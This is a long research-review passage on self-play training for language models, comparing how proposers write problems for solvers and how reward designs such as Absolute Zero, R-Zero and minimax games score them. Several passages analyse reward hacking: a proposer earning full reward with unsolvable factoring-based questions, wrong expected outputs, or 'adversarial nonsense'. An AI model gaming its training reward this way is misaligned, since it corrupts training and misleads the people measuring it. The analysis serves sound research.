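Balepur, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Question Answering*, studied whether models can answer questions they wrote themselves. They gave each model an answer, such as 488, and asked for a one-sentence question to which that was the only possible answer. In a separate prompt, the same model answered its own question. They tested 16 models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3, on 3,443 answers. The answers were whole numbers between 100 and 999, numbers with a label, such as "127 countries", and well-known or obscure facts.

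GPT-4, given the answer 488, wrote a question asking for the sum of the first eight prime numbers. It then answered that question correctly, with 77. A grader using 488 as the key would have recorded a solver failure, although the error was in the question. Balepur and colleagues therefore had a judge model check the question and the answer separately. Its verdicts on the questions agreed with those of human reviewers about 90% of the time.

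| Does the question fit the given answer? | Is the model's later answer right? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Consistent |
| No | Yes | Flawed question, answered correctly |
| Yes | No | Valid problem that the model fails |
| No | No | Flawed question, answered wrongly |

These combinations covered 91% of the results. Most models often contradicted themselves on both kinds of numerical answer, with GPT-4o the main exception, but they were fairly consistent on factual answers. When the answer was numerical, the contradiction usually involved a flawed question, whether or not the model answered it correctly. These contradictions rarely came from the model failing a valid question. When models contradicted themselves on obscure facts, it was usually because they could not answer their own valid question.

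The valid problems that models failed were mostly about obscure facts. One plausible reason is that the writer has the answer in its prompt and the solver doesn't. A model that sees the title *The Hunt in the Forest* may recall that Paolo Uccello painted it, but may be unable to produce the title when asked for Uccello's final painting. This lets a proposer write valid questions that its solver can't answer, but it doesn't require the proposer to predict those failures. Balepur and colleagues did not ask for hard questions, and nothing in the results indicates that the models expected to fail the questions they wrote.

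Balepur and colleagues read 30 questions per model from the set of numbers with labels. Of the questions that did not fit the given answer, 30% to nearly 60%, depending on the model, were impossible to answer as written. Most of these were too vague or assumed something false. GPT-4 generated a question about how many people attended "the annual community festival last year". Claude 3 Opus generated one about how old Jonathan, the world's oldest tortoise, was when he died in 2022, but Jonathan was still alive.

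The other flawed questions were clear but had a different answer from the intended one. For the intended answer "127 countries", Opus asked how many UN members have no Security Council veto, and later answered correctly that there are 188. Opus answered its own invalid questions correctly in 33% of cases, so it often had the knowledge to expose the flaw but did not use it while writing the question.

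The flawed questions also tended to be harder. When strong models wrote a flawed question for a plain number, it often combined several steps, like GPT-4's sum of primes. Their good questions usually needed one calculation or one familiar fact, such as the number of days in a leap year. A proposer that kept its hardest-looking drafts would therefore have kept many of the flawed ones.

These models are from 2024, and they wrote without reasoning first. GPT-4's accuracy at writing questions for plain numbers rose by about 15 points when it reasoned step by step, but it was still well below its accuracy at answering. The models seem to have failed partly by falling back on habitual questions. Llama 3 70B wrote 379 duplicate questions for the plain numbers, even though the answers it had to fit were changing. A newer model that works out the answer before it settles on a question should make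 fewer of these mistakes.

### Asking for a question that the model will get wrong

In *The Self-Execution Benchmark*, Ezra, Weizman and Azaria (2025) asked each model for a multiple-choice question that it would probably fail, along with the correct answer and a reason to expect that failure. Nearly all the models wrote factual questions and then answered them correctly.

A small Llama model wrote a question about the capital of France, and its stated reason was that it might choose Berlin. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote one about the exact value of the gravitational constant, because it would supposedly have to recall precise digits. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote one about which fruit commonly called a berry is not botanically a berry, and its stated reason was that everyday usage dominates its training text. The last two are sensible reasons why a language model or a person might answer incorrectly, but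 they weren't true of the models that gave them.

The evidence is thin because Ezra and colleagues give examples rather than failure rates and describe only one short request. But the same models were better at judging questions than at writing them. Their ability to judge was modest and did not help them much with writing. Given four exam questions with their answers, the larger models put about 70% of the pairs in the right order of difficulty for themselves, and the smaller ones about 60%, where guessing gives 50%. Difficulty depended on whether the model got the question wrong and, among questions with the same result, on how much it wrote.

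Part of the difficulty comes from the request, which required a correct answer. A model that can produce a fact while writing a question can usually produce it again while answering. Ezra and colleagues point out that a model could get around this by starting from the answer. For example, it could multiply two large primes and ask for a digit of each factor, since multiplying is far easier than factoring. None of the models tried anything like this.

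Such a question would be valid, but every solver would fail it, including the model that wrote it. Its own-solver advantage and learnability reward would both be zero. If researchers counted only a model's failures on its own valid questions, the model could get a perfect score by learning one technique from cryptography.

Models also tend to write easy questions when nobody asks them to predict their own failures. *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (2025) compared model-written questions with human-written ones from two reading-comprehension tests, after removing invalid questions. With one exception, the solvers did better on the model-written versions.

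### Problems that a model can check but not solve

The gap between writing a problem and solving it is more useful in programming. In a programming contest, a program has to be both correct and fast enough to handle large inputs. A model may be able to write a slow program that tries every possibility but not find the fast method. The slow program then gives reliable answers on small inputs, even though the model cannot solve the full problem.

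In *AutoCode* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), a model generated contest problems by changing some of the conditions of an existing problem from the contest site Codeforces. It then wrote a fast solution and a slow one for the new problem. The system accepted the problem only if the two programs agreed on every input the slow one could finish. This check raised the share of problems with a correct fast solution from 86% to 94%.

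About 4.2% of the generated problems were solvable by people or other models but not by the model that wrote them. Only about 5% more were in the range that a learnability reward would favor, where the model succeeded on 10% to 50% of its attempts. The prompt asked for a new problem and its solution, not for one the model would fail, so these rates suggest what a proposer might produce when it isn't trying to make its solver fail.

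If the model invents a valid problem but gets the fast solution wrong, the two programs disagree and the check rejects the problem. But a proposer is meant to produce valid problems that its own weights can't solve. Any validity check that depends on the proposer's own solution will tend to remove them. The Absolute Zero Reasoner avoids this for its output-prediction tasks, where Python computes the answer key.

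Zhou and colleagues also found that the models could make problems harder. When the originals were rated below 2,200 on the Codeforces difficulty scale, the new problems were on average 334 points harder. That scale is based on human contestants' results, so the increase shows control over general difficulty but doesn't show that the model knew which changes would make it in particular fail.

### Probing two solvers before writing

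In *ASK-E* (Pratt, Park and colleagues, 2026), a model in the role of "asker" has to write a maths question that exactly one of two solvers gets right. The question therefore can't be so hard that both solvers fail or so easy that both succeed. A learnability reward similarly discourages questions that are too hard or too easy, but it uses a single solver.

The 20 solvers are 17 open models with 1.5 to 27 billion weights and three versions of Google's Gemini Flash. They form 190 pairs, and each asker meets every pair ten times, for a total of 1,900 sessions per asker. In a session, the asker puts four probing questions to both solvers, one at a time, and sees each solver's answer with a short summary of its method. It then writes a final question but does not see the result. The prompts identify the solvers only as Model 1 and Model 2.

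In one session, the asker was Gemini 3.1 Pro and the solvers were Ministral-3-3B and Qwen3.5-27B. Both solvers correctly found the remainder when 2023 to the power 2023 is divided by 100, then completed a number sequence. The third question was how many eight-letter strings of A, B and C never contain "AB". Qwen correctly answered 2,584, while Ministral answered 1,393. Both solved the fourth question, about rolling dice. The final question again involved counting strings, with six letters drawn from A, B, C and D. Qwen correctly answered 2,911, while Ministral answered 2,397.

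The asker wrote a valid problem that exploited a weakness in the solver, but it found that weakness through the solver's wrong answer in the third round. Any model that saw the same exchange could have used that information.

The table gives the results for all five askers. The shares of questions that were too easy come from an earlier draft in which Pratt and colleagues used slightly different grading.

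| Asker | Exactly one solver right | Both solvers right |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.9% | 44% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 37.4% | 51% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 37.2% | 47% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 27.2% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 25.2% | 71% |

Even after four rounds of probing, askers most often failed by writing a question that both solvers could answer, and the less successful askers did this more often. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best when one solver was small and the other large, because questions across a wide range of difficulty would work. It did worst when both solvers were strong, because the question then had to be very hard and fall within a narrow range of difficulty.

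Flawed questions seem to have had little effect on these figures. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved each final question three times to provide the answer key, and a session counted as a failure for the asker if the three answers disagreed. They disagreed in no more than 1% of any asker's sessions. Agreement doesn't prove that a question is sound, because a model can misread a vague question the same way three times. But when Pratt and colleagues regraded every session with Claude Opus 5, no asker's success rate changed by more than 0.6 points.

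Flawed drafts were again a problem when Qwen3.5-4B was trained to write questions. It helped to reward questions that were too easy more than ones that were too hard, possibly because unclear questions tend to be classed as too hard.

### How much of the success came from feedback

Pratt and colleagues also had Gemini 3.1 Pro write 50 questions without any probing and tried each one on all 190 pairs. The success rate fell from 44.9% to 16.3%. Both solvers answered correctly in 81.7% of cases, and most of the remaining successes involved the weakest solvers. Pratt and colleagues conclude that most of the performance comes from probing and fitting questions to the pair.

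That conclusion is fair, but without probing, the asker had no results to learn from and also did not know which pair of solvers it was writing for. Even a model with perfect knowledge of all 20 solvers would have had the same difficulty, because no single question can split every pair. The fall to 16.3% therefore doesn't show that models lack prior knowledge of solvers. An experimenter could test for that knowledge by naming the two solvers in the prompt and withholding their answers.

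Trial and error could also account for part of the gain. The prompt allows the asker to reuse a probing question as its final one, so it can simply keep a question that has already split the pair. If each untargeted question has a 16.3% chance of doing this, the chance that at least one in four succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.163)⁴ ≈ 0.51.

This is more than the 44.9% that Gemini 3.1 Pro achieved. The calculation is generous because it treats all pairs as equally easy to split and assumes that a question that splits a pair once will do so again. Realistic differences between pairs would lower the figure, perhaps substantially. Still, an asker could achieve much of the best score without understanding why a solver failed.

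Pratt and colleagues compared the questions each asker wrote for an easy pair of solvers, two small models, with those it wrote for a hard pair, two Gemini Flash models. They gave both sets to a separate small solver, Qwen3.5-2B. When the asker was a frontier model, Qwen3.5-2B failed the questions written for the hard pair much more often. With weaker askers, there was little or no difference. So a strong asker can use a few answers to judge how good its solvers are and adjust the difficulty to suit them, rather than just repeating questions that happened to work.

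### General difficulty or a particular weakness

If questions differed only in general difficulty, then whenever only one solver in a pair got a question right, it would be the stronger one. This was nearly true when Gemini 3.1 Pro asked the questions. The weaker solver was right in only 75 of the 853 sessions that split a pair this way (8.8%). When one solver had fewer than four billion weights and the other more than eight billion, the weaker solver was right in 9 of 288 (3.1%).

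Pratt and colleagues identified the weaker solver by counting correct answers on those same questions. This lowers the percentage because the weaker solver, by definition, can't win more than half of the splits. With four or five splits per pair, coin flips would give it roughly 30%. The observed 8.8% is still far below that, so the askers were mostly finding real and consistent gaps.

Consistent gaps can come from general difficulty or from a particular weakness in the weaker solver. Ministral-3-3B's failure at counting strings fits either explanation. The question may have been too hard for any model of that size, or Ministral may be unusually bad at this kind of counting. Giving the question to several other solvers of similar overall ability would help tell these apart. If most of them solved it, the asker would have found a weakness specific to Ministral.

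A proposer in self-play can earn its reward by writing problems that are generally difficult or problems that expose a particular weakness in its solver. The overall success rates in *ASK-E* don't separate the two.

### When the asker is also one of the solvers

Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.5-4B are both askers and solvers in *ASK-E*, so each was sometimes given a pair that included itself. The paper breaks down results by pair only for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is not one of the 20 solvers. The totals in the table cannot show whether an asker does better on pairs that include itself, because each solver belongs to only 19 of the 190 pairs. Even a 20-point advantage on those pairs would raise the asker's total by only two points.

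These sessions would be an odd test of self-targeting for the larger Qwen model. It is probably one of the strongest solvers, so in most of its pairs it would naturally succeed by writing a question that it can solve and its partner can't. The smaller model would more often have to write a question that it would fail itself. Neither model had any indication that Model 1 or Model 2 was a copy of itself, unless it recognised its own style in the summaries.

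Pratt and colleagues released sessions along with their code. If these include the sessions of both Qwen askers, they would be enough to calculate an own-solver advantage from four failure rates, each based on 190 questions. At failure rates of around 30%, the advantage would have a 95% margin of error of about 13 points, so only a large one would be detectable. The two askers also chose different probing questions, so they worked from different feedback.

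Other studies already have grids of writers and solvers that could be used for this calculation. Hong and colleagues report how each of their eight models did on each writer's questions. *BenchBench* (2026) uses a similar grid to check whether models have an advantage on tests written by themselves or by models from the same family. But Hong and colleagues asked their writers for questions that expose a likely misunderstanding, regardless of the reader. A grid like theirs shows whether a model's questions happen to be easier or harder for the model itself. A deliberate attempt to write questions that the model fails would have to beat that baseline.

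That baseline may well work against the proposer. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, found that tests written by a model systematically favour that model. They worked mainly on translation, where each model wrote the texts to be translated and marked the results. The bias was strong enough that each model ranked itself first, regardless of its results on the other models' tests. It came partly from the marking and partly from the texts, because each model wrote in a characteristic style that it also translated well.

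When the model that writes the questions also supplies the answer key, the key can add to this bias. *Silencer* (2025) treats the source of the questions and the source of the answer key separately, and attributes the bias to several factors. Self-play with an independent key would avoid the bias that comes from marking, but not the bias that comes from style. A model writes most readily about things that are common in its training text, and it also tends to get those things right. If the same holds for maths and code, a shared-weight proposer that isn't trying to write hard problems will start with an own-solver advantage below zero, and would need some inside knowledge to reach zero.

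## Which failures can the proposer's reward detect?

Most self-play systems reward a proposer for a failure only when the solver's attempts disagree. If the solver makes the same mistake every time, the proposer gets little or no reward for finding it. Training therefore favours problems the solver is unsure about over problems it consistently gets wrong. Rewarding every failure would fix this, but a proposer could then get as much reward for a nonsensical problem as for one that exposes a real weakness.

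### Three ways to reward a proposer

The Absolute Zero Reasoner grades its solver's attempts against the output of a program run in Python. The proposer's reward is 1 minus the solver's pass rate, or 0 if the pass rate is 0 or 1.

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, needed another method because their proposer writes maths problems, which come with no program to run. Their solver answers each problem ten times, and its most common answer becomes the answer key. If p̂ is the share of attempts that match this answer, the proposer's reward is

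1 − 2|p̂ − ½|,

minus a penalty for problems that resemble others in the same batch. The reward peaks at 1 when half the attempts match and falls to 0 when they all do. Huang and colleagues call p̂ the solver's accuracy, but it measures agreement. The proposer earns the same reward whether the answer that half the attempts share is right or wrong.

*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* uses a minimax game in which the proposer tries to lower a score that the solver tries to raise. The solver answers a question q several times, a reward function scores each answer, and V(q) is the average score. The proposer's reward is −V(q), and its advantage is V̄ − V(q), where V̄ is the batch average. A positive advantage makes the model more likely to write similar questions.

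### The same wrong answer eight times

Suppose the proposer writes a program that returns `-7 % 3`, the remainder when −7 is divided by 3. In Python the result is 2, but the solver follows the rule of some other programming languages and answers −1 in all eight attempts. To compare the three designs, assume that each uses eight attempts and that the minimax game scores a correct answer 1 and a wrong one 0.

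| Design | Answer key | Recorded result | Proposer's reward | Possible rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero Reasoner | 2, from Python | 0 of 8 correct | 0 | 0 to 0.875 |
| R-Zero | −1, from the vote | 8 of 8 correct | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| Minimax game | 2, from Python | 0 of 8 correct | 0 | −1 to 0 |

The reward is 0 in every row, but 0 is the highest possible reward only in the minimax game. If the average score in the batch is 0.6 in that game, this problem has an advantage of 0.6, and the proposer learns to write more problems like it. In the other two designs, the proposer gets no more reward than it would for a trivial problem such as 1 + 1.

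If the solver answers −1 five times and 2, the correct answer, three times, all three designs detect some difficulty. The Absolute Zero Reasoner's proposer receives a reward of 0.625, and R-Zero's receives 0.75. But R-Zero also trains its solver on the majority answer, so it would reward the five wrong attempts and make the solver more likely to answer −1.

An error can go almost unnoticed even if the solver sometimes avoids it. Under the expected-reward formula from the first section, a problem the solver gets right 5% of the time earns the Absolute Zero Reasoner's proposer about 0.29 on average, compared with a maximum of about 0.65. At 1%, the expected reward is 0.07.

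It makes sense to give the proposer so little reward for these problems, because many self-play systems can't train the solver on them. These systems use GRPO, a training method that compares the solver's attempts at the same problem and reinforces those that did better than average. If all eight attempts fail, none is better than the others, so there is nothing to reinforce. A reward of zero discourages the proposer from generating such problems, but it also doesn't train the proposer to identify them.

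In Ackerman's delegation experiments, models' choices tracked their own uncertainty more closely than whether they were right. R-Zero's reward measures something close to uncertainty, so a shared-weight proposer might be able to use its own uncertainty to earn that reward. When a model makes the same error consistently, it has little uncertainty to detect, and R-Zero doesn't reward its proposer for finding such errors.

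### How often solvers are consistently wrong

Consistent errors can be common. *Tempo-Zero* (Zhu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) trained shared-weight models to write and answer questions about short computer-generated videos. The program that draws each video also supplies the correct answers, so the researchers could check what a majority vote would have done. They examined 7,420 groups of eight attempts at the same question.

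The vote would have chosen a wrong answer in 52.5% of the groups. In 26.3% of all groups, at least one attempt was right but lost the vote. That leaves about 26% with no correct attempt, including the 14.8% in which all eight attempts chose the same wrong option. The Absolute Zero Reasoner's reward would be zero for every group with no correct attempt, even though the answer key was right.

These rates are probably higher than they would be for maths problems with open-ended answers. The questions were mostly multiple choice, which makes it easier for eight attempts to give the same answer, and the solvers were weak. On a separate set of questions, the larger of the two main models was right only 26% of the time before training.

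Reasoning makes the remaining errors more consistent. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) ran Qwen3 models of two sizes on five sets of questions, with reasoning mode on and off but the same weights, and measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem matched. The rate was higher with reasoning in all ten comparisons. For the smaller model on competition maths, it rose from 38% to 51%.

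Reasoning also lowered the average share of problems on which fewer than half the attempts were right, from 37% to 14%. A proposer whose solver reasons at length would therefore have fewer failures to find, and its reward would miss a larger share of them.

The problem doesn't seem to go away in larger models. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) defines a self-consistent error as a wrong answer that a model gives in its most likely response and again in 15 random samples. According to Althoubi's summary, such errors stayed as common or became more common as models grew. A detector based on disagreement between samples had an AUROC of 0.88 for other errors but 0.46 for self-consistent ones, which is worse than guessing.

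### Rewarding every failure

The minimax game does reward consistent errors, but it also rewards questions with no good answer. *Language Self-Play* trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to follow general instructions. After 500 rounds, the proposer produced a question about how Montessori classrooms differ from traditional ones. After 1,000, it produced a request for a submarine that could dive to 100 metres using only a 12-litre scuba tank of air. The solver's response called this "highly challenging, if not impossible", but still gave a design. After 1,500, the proposer produced a request for a new programming language, with a compiler, in under 1,000 characters.

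Failing such a request does not necessarily mean the solver has a weakness. The marking is also less reliable than in the worked example, because a separate reward model (a network trained to predict which responses people prefer) scored the answers. If that model gives a high score to a fluent but wrong answer, the proposer loses reward for a request that exposed a real error.

In some runs, the game turned into what the researchers call "adversarial nonsense". With one reward model, the solver learned to answer most requests in Python, whether or not that helped. As a safeguard, the researchers penalised the model for moving too far from its original behaviour, which discourages meaningless strings of text. They also had the original model score the quality of each exchange out of seven, and added the score to both players' rewards.

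The quality score is a weak check on validity because none of its seven points depends on whether the task is possible. Two points are for a clear request, and the submarine question would probably earn both. The other five are for a good response, so the proposer now gains when its solver answers well, which works against the purpose of the game.

Still, the quality score helped training. The researchers started from a model they had already trained on an existing set of instructions. A judge preferred this model's answers to the base model's answers 40.9% of the time. Further self-play raised that rate to 43.1% with the quality score, but lowered it to 40.0% without the score.

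*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) developed this design further. Its proposer earns 1 minus the average score that a judge model gives the solver, less a penalty for repetition. J-Zero also trains the judge, in part to prefer the solver's answers to the proposer's, since only the solver practises answering. It kept improving for at least ten iterations, while the comparison systems got worse after two.

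Even here, the solver rarely trains on its consistent errors. After training the proposer, Chu and colleagues collect a large pool of its tasks and keep those on which the solver's scores vary most. Scores vary little on a task the solver always fails, so such tasks tend to be filtered out. If the solver and proposer make the same mistake, training the judge to prefer one's answer over the other's won't help it detect that mistake.

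### When the proposer writes the answer key

An alternative to voting is to have the proposer supply the answer to its own problem. With shared weights, this can hide the errors that the proposer should find. If the model evaluates `-7 % 3` as −1 instead of the correct answer, 2, it may write −1 in the answer key and then give −1 in all eight attempts. The recorded pass rate is then 8 out of 8, so a learnability reward is zero, and the minimax game gives the proposer −1, the lowest possible reward. If one attempt does produce 2, it counts as wrong because it doesn't match the key.

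The Absolute Zero Reasoner doesn't rely on its proposer for correct outputs, even in tasks where the solver must reconstruct a program from examples. Zhao and colleagues have the proposer write only new inputs, and Python calculates the matching outputs. R-Zero's prompt asks the proposer for a final answer, but the system takes its training labels from the solver's vote.

*Self-Questioning Language Models* uses different methods for maths and code. For arithmetic and algebra, the most common of the solver's four attempts becomes the key. The proposer earns 1 if the attempts differ and 0 if they all match. (Chen and colleagues also describe a reward of 0 when all four answers are different, although their formula would give 1.)

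One of the paper's examples shows how a wrong answer could win such a vote. The proposer wrote 384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111, which equals about 235.69. The solver calculated 384 ÷ 104 as roughly 3.69, kept only the 3 and answered 235. If the solver had rounded down in its other attempts too, the system would have recorded 235 as correct and the problem as too easy.

For code, the proposer writes a programming problem and five tests, each with an input and an expected output. The solver's reward is the fraction of tests its program passes, and the proposer earns 1 if the program passes some but not all of them. Because this reward depends on differences between tests rather than between attempts, it can detect a consistent error. For example, a solver whose programs always mishandle an empty list might pass four of the five tests on every attempt, and the proposer would earn 1 each time.

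But the proposer writes the expected outputs without running any code. Suppose one of its five tests expects −1 as the remainder when −7 is divided by 3. The solver's program correctly uses Python's `%` operator and prints 2, so it fails that test. If it passes the other four, the proposer earns a reward of 1. The tests can therefore reveal real partial failures, but the proposer can also earn reward by writing wrong expected outputs.

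Both methods improved the models on outside tests. Accuracy rose from 79% to 95% on three-digit multiplication, from 44% to 60% on algebra and from 32% to 39% on programming problems. Models rewarded only for correct formatting reached 83% on multiplication and 55% on algebra, so some of the gain in algebra may have little to do with the vote. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that if the model keeps giving the same wrong answer, their system cannot correct it.

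### How accurate R-Zero's votes are

Huang and colleagues compared R-Zero's voted answers with those of two stronger models separately, GPT-4o (on 200 questions from each iteration) and Gemini. The table gives the share of voted answers that matched for a solver with four billion weights.

| Iteration | Checked by GPT-4o | Checked by Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.0% | 71.0% |
| 2 | 69.0% | 56.2% |
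| 3 | 63.0% | 48.8% |
| 4 | not reported | 42.2% |

The two columns differ by 8 to 14 points, so the exact level is uncertain. Neither checking model is always right, and a checker that shares the solver's mistakes would make the votes look more accurate than they are. But accuracy clearly declines in both columns. It was lower still when one model played both roles. *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a similar fall, from 72% to 61% over three rounds, for VisPlay, which trains on questions about images.

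The decline occurred partly because the proposer learned to write harder questions. The first iteration's solver scored 59% on the first set and 47% on the third. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that the majority answer is wrong much more often as questions get harder. It also describes how these errors persist, because rewarding a popular wrong answer makes it more popular.

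In R-Zero, this process could turn an error the reward detects into one it misses. The system trains its solver only on questions where between three and seven of the ten attempts match the most common answer. Suppose five attempts give the same wrong answer. The proposer earns the full reward, and training makes that answer more common. Once eight or more attempts agree, the question leaves the solver's training set. When all ten agree, the proposer earns nothing for the question, just as it would for an easy one, even though the solver's answer is still wrong.

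Even so, wrong votes may harm the solver's general ability less than the table suggests. The 4-billion-weight model's maths scores rose until the third iteration, when Gemini agreed with fewer than half of its labels, and fell in the fourth. The 0.6-billion-weight model began to decline after the first iteration, when about 71% of its labels were right. Huang and colleagues conclude that wrong labels are not the only cause of the decline, and suggest that training a model on material it wrote may also make it less varied or amplify its biases.

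*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) offers an explanation. Each weight update combines many problems, so errors that push in unrelated directions largely cancel out. Randomly reversing up to 30% of correct labels left the overall direction of training intact, but reversing the same share according to a common rule destroyed it. In the five models tested, majority-vote errors behaved like random ones.

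That helps the solver more than the proposer. A proposer's reward depends on how the system marks each of its problems, and a wrong vote can still hide a failure. A proposer might also make the errors less random by writing many problems that share a weakness, such as negative remainders. The wrong labels would then follow a common rule, which is the harmful case.

### Documents, human examples and better votes

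In *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), one model plays both roles, but only the proposer sees the document from which it writes a question and extracts the answer. If the document gives a treaty's correct date, the proposer can write a sound question and answer key even though the model has learned the wrong date. Using documents raised a four-billion-weight model's average score across maths and general reasoning tests to 43.9%, compared with 40.7% without them.

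The answer key can still be wrong, because the proposer may misread the document or make a mistake in a question that requires several steps. And a correct key doesn't make consistent errors profitable. SPICE's reward depends on the variance of the marks, which is p(1 − p) for a pass rate of p:

exp(−(variance − 0.25)² / 0.02).

The reward is 1 when the solver gets four of eight attempts right (variance 0.25) and about 0.04 when it gets none or all of them right (variance 0). A badly formatted question gets −0.1, so a question the solver consistently fails scores only slightly higher than one the system rejects.

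Liu and colleagues compared proposer rewards in the same system. Average test scores were 44.9% with their own reward, 43.6% with R-Zero's and 40.7% with the Absolute Zero Reasoner's. The first two rewards, which peak at an even split, trained better solvers in this comparison. They may be worse at exposing consistent errors, but the comparison did not measure this.

Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, add a little human data to R-Zero. They take 1% or 5% of a collection of 232,000 questions with answers, show the proposer up to five of these as examples each time it writes, and include them in the solver's training. For a model with eight billion weights, the average score across nine tests was:

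| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | 53.7 |
| With 1% of the human data | 55.1 |
| With 5% of the human data | 56.7 |
| Separate system using all the human data | 56.0 |

The human examples also kept the questions more natural. In plain R-Zero, the variety of wording fell by almost half in the first 50 training steps, and then the questions became extremely long. Yu and colleagues attribute much of the increase in difficulty to this length rather than to deeper reasoning.

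But the proposer's reward is the same as R-Zero's, so the proposer still gets no reward when the solver's attempts agree on a wrong answer. The human questions don't fully solve this, because the solver trains mainly on questions it gets right between 30% and 70% of the time, and a human question it always gets wrong falls outside that range.

Other researchers have tried to improve the vote itself. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* gives more weight to answers that pass an outside check. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes a method that intervenes when correct answers start to disappear from the votes. Such methods can help a correct answer that is losing the vote, but they can't help when all eight attempts give the same wrong answer.

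Tempo-Zero goes further by giving some reward for questions the solver always gets wrong. It adjusts the pass rate before calculating the reward, so that no result counts as 0% or 100%. With s correct attempts out of eight, it uses p = (s + 1) / 10 and a learnability reward of 4p(1 − p). The proposer's full reward averages this with a score for locating events in the video. The learnability reward is 0.36 if no attempt is correct, compared with 1 for an even split. It is also 0.36 if all eight are correct, so it cannot by itself distinguish a consistent failure from an easy question.

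Two other parts of the system partly compensate for this. The solver gets partial credit for identifying the relevant event in the video, so it can learn from differences between attempts even when all eight choose the wrong option. Zhu and colleagues also include the solver's past pass rates in the proposer's prompt. These rates show which events the solver keeps getting wrong, but any model given the same prompt would have the same information.

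## What changes when the proposer is trained, frozen or given its own weights?

Training the proposer usually produces a better solver, though an untrained proposer often provides most of the improvement. Two research groups have compared shared and separate weights, and both found that the solver did better when the proposer had its own. These results seem to count against the idea that shared weights give the proposer useful knowledge, but they only measure how good the solver becomes. A proposer could know exactly where its solver fails even if training the proposer harms the solver in some other way.

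### How much a trained proposer adds

Zhao and colleagues trained a version of the Absolute Zero Reasoner in which the proposer kept writing problems but only the solver earned rewards. The model averaged 45.4 on outside tests of code and maths, compared with 46.8 when both roles earned rewards. The base model scored 39.8, so rewarding only the solver achieved 5.6 of the 7.0 points gained by rewarding both.

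The remaining 1.4 points are a small difference for these tests, because two of the six maths tests have only 30 questions each, and a single answer on either one moves the overall average by almost 0.3 points. The proposer's prompt mattered more. When Zhao and colleagues removed the earlier programs from it, the average fell to 43.8. They conclude that training the proposer "may not be the most critical factor for now".

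This untrained proposer shared the solver's weights, so it always had whatever caused the solver's latest mistakes. If sharing weights gave a proposer knowledge of its solver without training, this version would have had that knowledge. To test this, Zhao and colleagues would have needed to compare it with a second untrained proposer, fixed at the base model's original weights and writing tasks for the same solver.

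Other systems do have a fixed proposer. *Tool-R0* (Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues, 2026) trained models to call software tools. Its proposer writes a user's request, a list of tools and the correct call, such as a flight search with the right dates. The solver sees the request and the list and must produce the call. Both roles start as copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and then train separately. Freezing the proposer at the start lowered the solver's average on five tool-use tests from 47.84 to 41.65.

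The table adds two other systems, OPT-Zero and R-Zero. In OPT-Zero, from *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play*, one model writes and solves planning problems, such as how many units of each product a factory should make. For R-Zero, Huang and colleagues also trained solvers on questions from an untrained proposer. The systems use different tests, so scores are comparable only within a row.

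| System | Weights | Base model | Proposer untrained | Proposer trained | Share of gain without proposer training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero Reasoner, 7B | Shared | 39.8 | 45.4 | 46.8 | 80% |
| OPT-Zero, 8B | Shared | 56.2 | 75.1 | 81.6 | 74% |
| Tool-R0, 1.5B | Separate | 24.9 | 41.7 | 47.8 | 73% |
| R-Zero, 4B | Separate | 42.6 | 45.0 | 49.9 | 33% |
| R-Zero, 8B | Separate | 48.6 | 52.1 | 53.7 | 68% |

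The shared-weight systems have the highest shares in the last column. This could be because sharing weights gives the proposer information about the solver, but the four systems train on different subjects, and many other differences between them could produce the same pattern. Practice at solving also makes the shared network better at writing correct code, so its problems improve even if it has no information about the solver's weak points.

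The solver can still influence its training problems when the proposer is frozen. In each round, Tool-R0's proposer writes 10,000 candidate tasks, and the system keeps 2,000. To choose them, the system has the solver attempt the tasks, drops those where the attempts don't support the proposer's answer, and orders the rest from easy to hard. The version with a frozen proposer appears to have kept this step. If so, its training tasks were still adapted to the solver.

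In another test, Acikgoz and colleagues trained the proposer as usual but removed the part of its reward that depends on the solver's pass rate. Performance fell by 4.30 points, compared with 6.19 when the proposer wasn't trained at all. The two drops aren't necessarily additive, but they suggest that much of the benefit of training the proposer came from feedback on the solver's pass rate.

### What training does to the problems

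As the first section described, the Absolute Zero Reasoner's problems get harder during training. But Chae and colleagues found a drawback to training the proposer. In a three-billion-weight version of the system, they tracked entropy, a measure of how varied a model's word choices are. It fell during training, and fell further when the proposer earned rewards than when only the solver did. They attribute the larger drop to updates from two roles, which they say double the pressure on the network to settle into fixed habits.

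Chae and colleagues nevertheless call the proposer the critical component, a stronger view than Zhao and colleagues take. Their measurements show that the problems become harder, but not that the added difficulty is what improves the solver. When they changed the reward to favour problems with a pass rate of one half, final validation accuracy fell by 2%.

*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* gives a clearer example of hard problems that don't help. Its system, SGS, tries to prove a fixed set of about 3,300 theorems in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The proposer receives each theorem the solver hasn't proved and writes an easier, related one. A third model, the Guide, scores the new theorem for relevance and clarity. The proposer's reward is this score multiplied by another based on the solver's pass rate.

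In one experiment, the researchers removed both the target theorems and the Guide, so the proposer's reward depended only on the solver's pass rate. The proposer learned to write many problems that the solver found difficult but could sometimes solve. But the solver proved no more of the target theorems than it did with ordinary reinforcement learning and no proposer.

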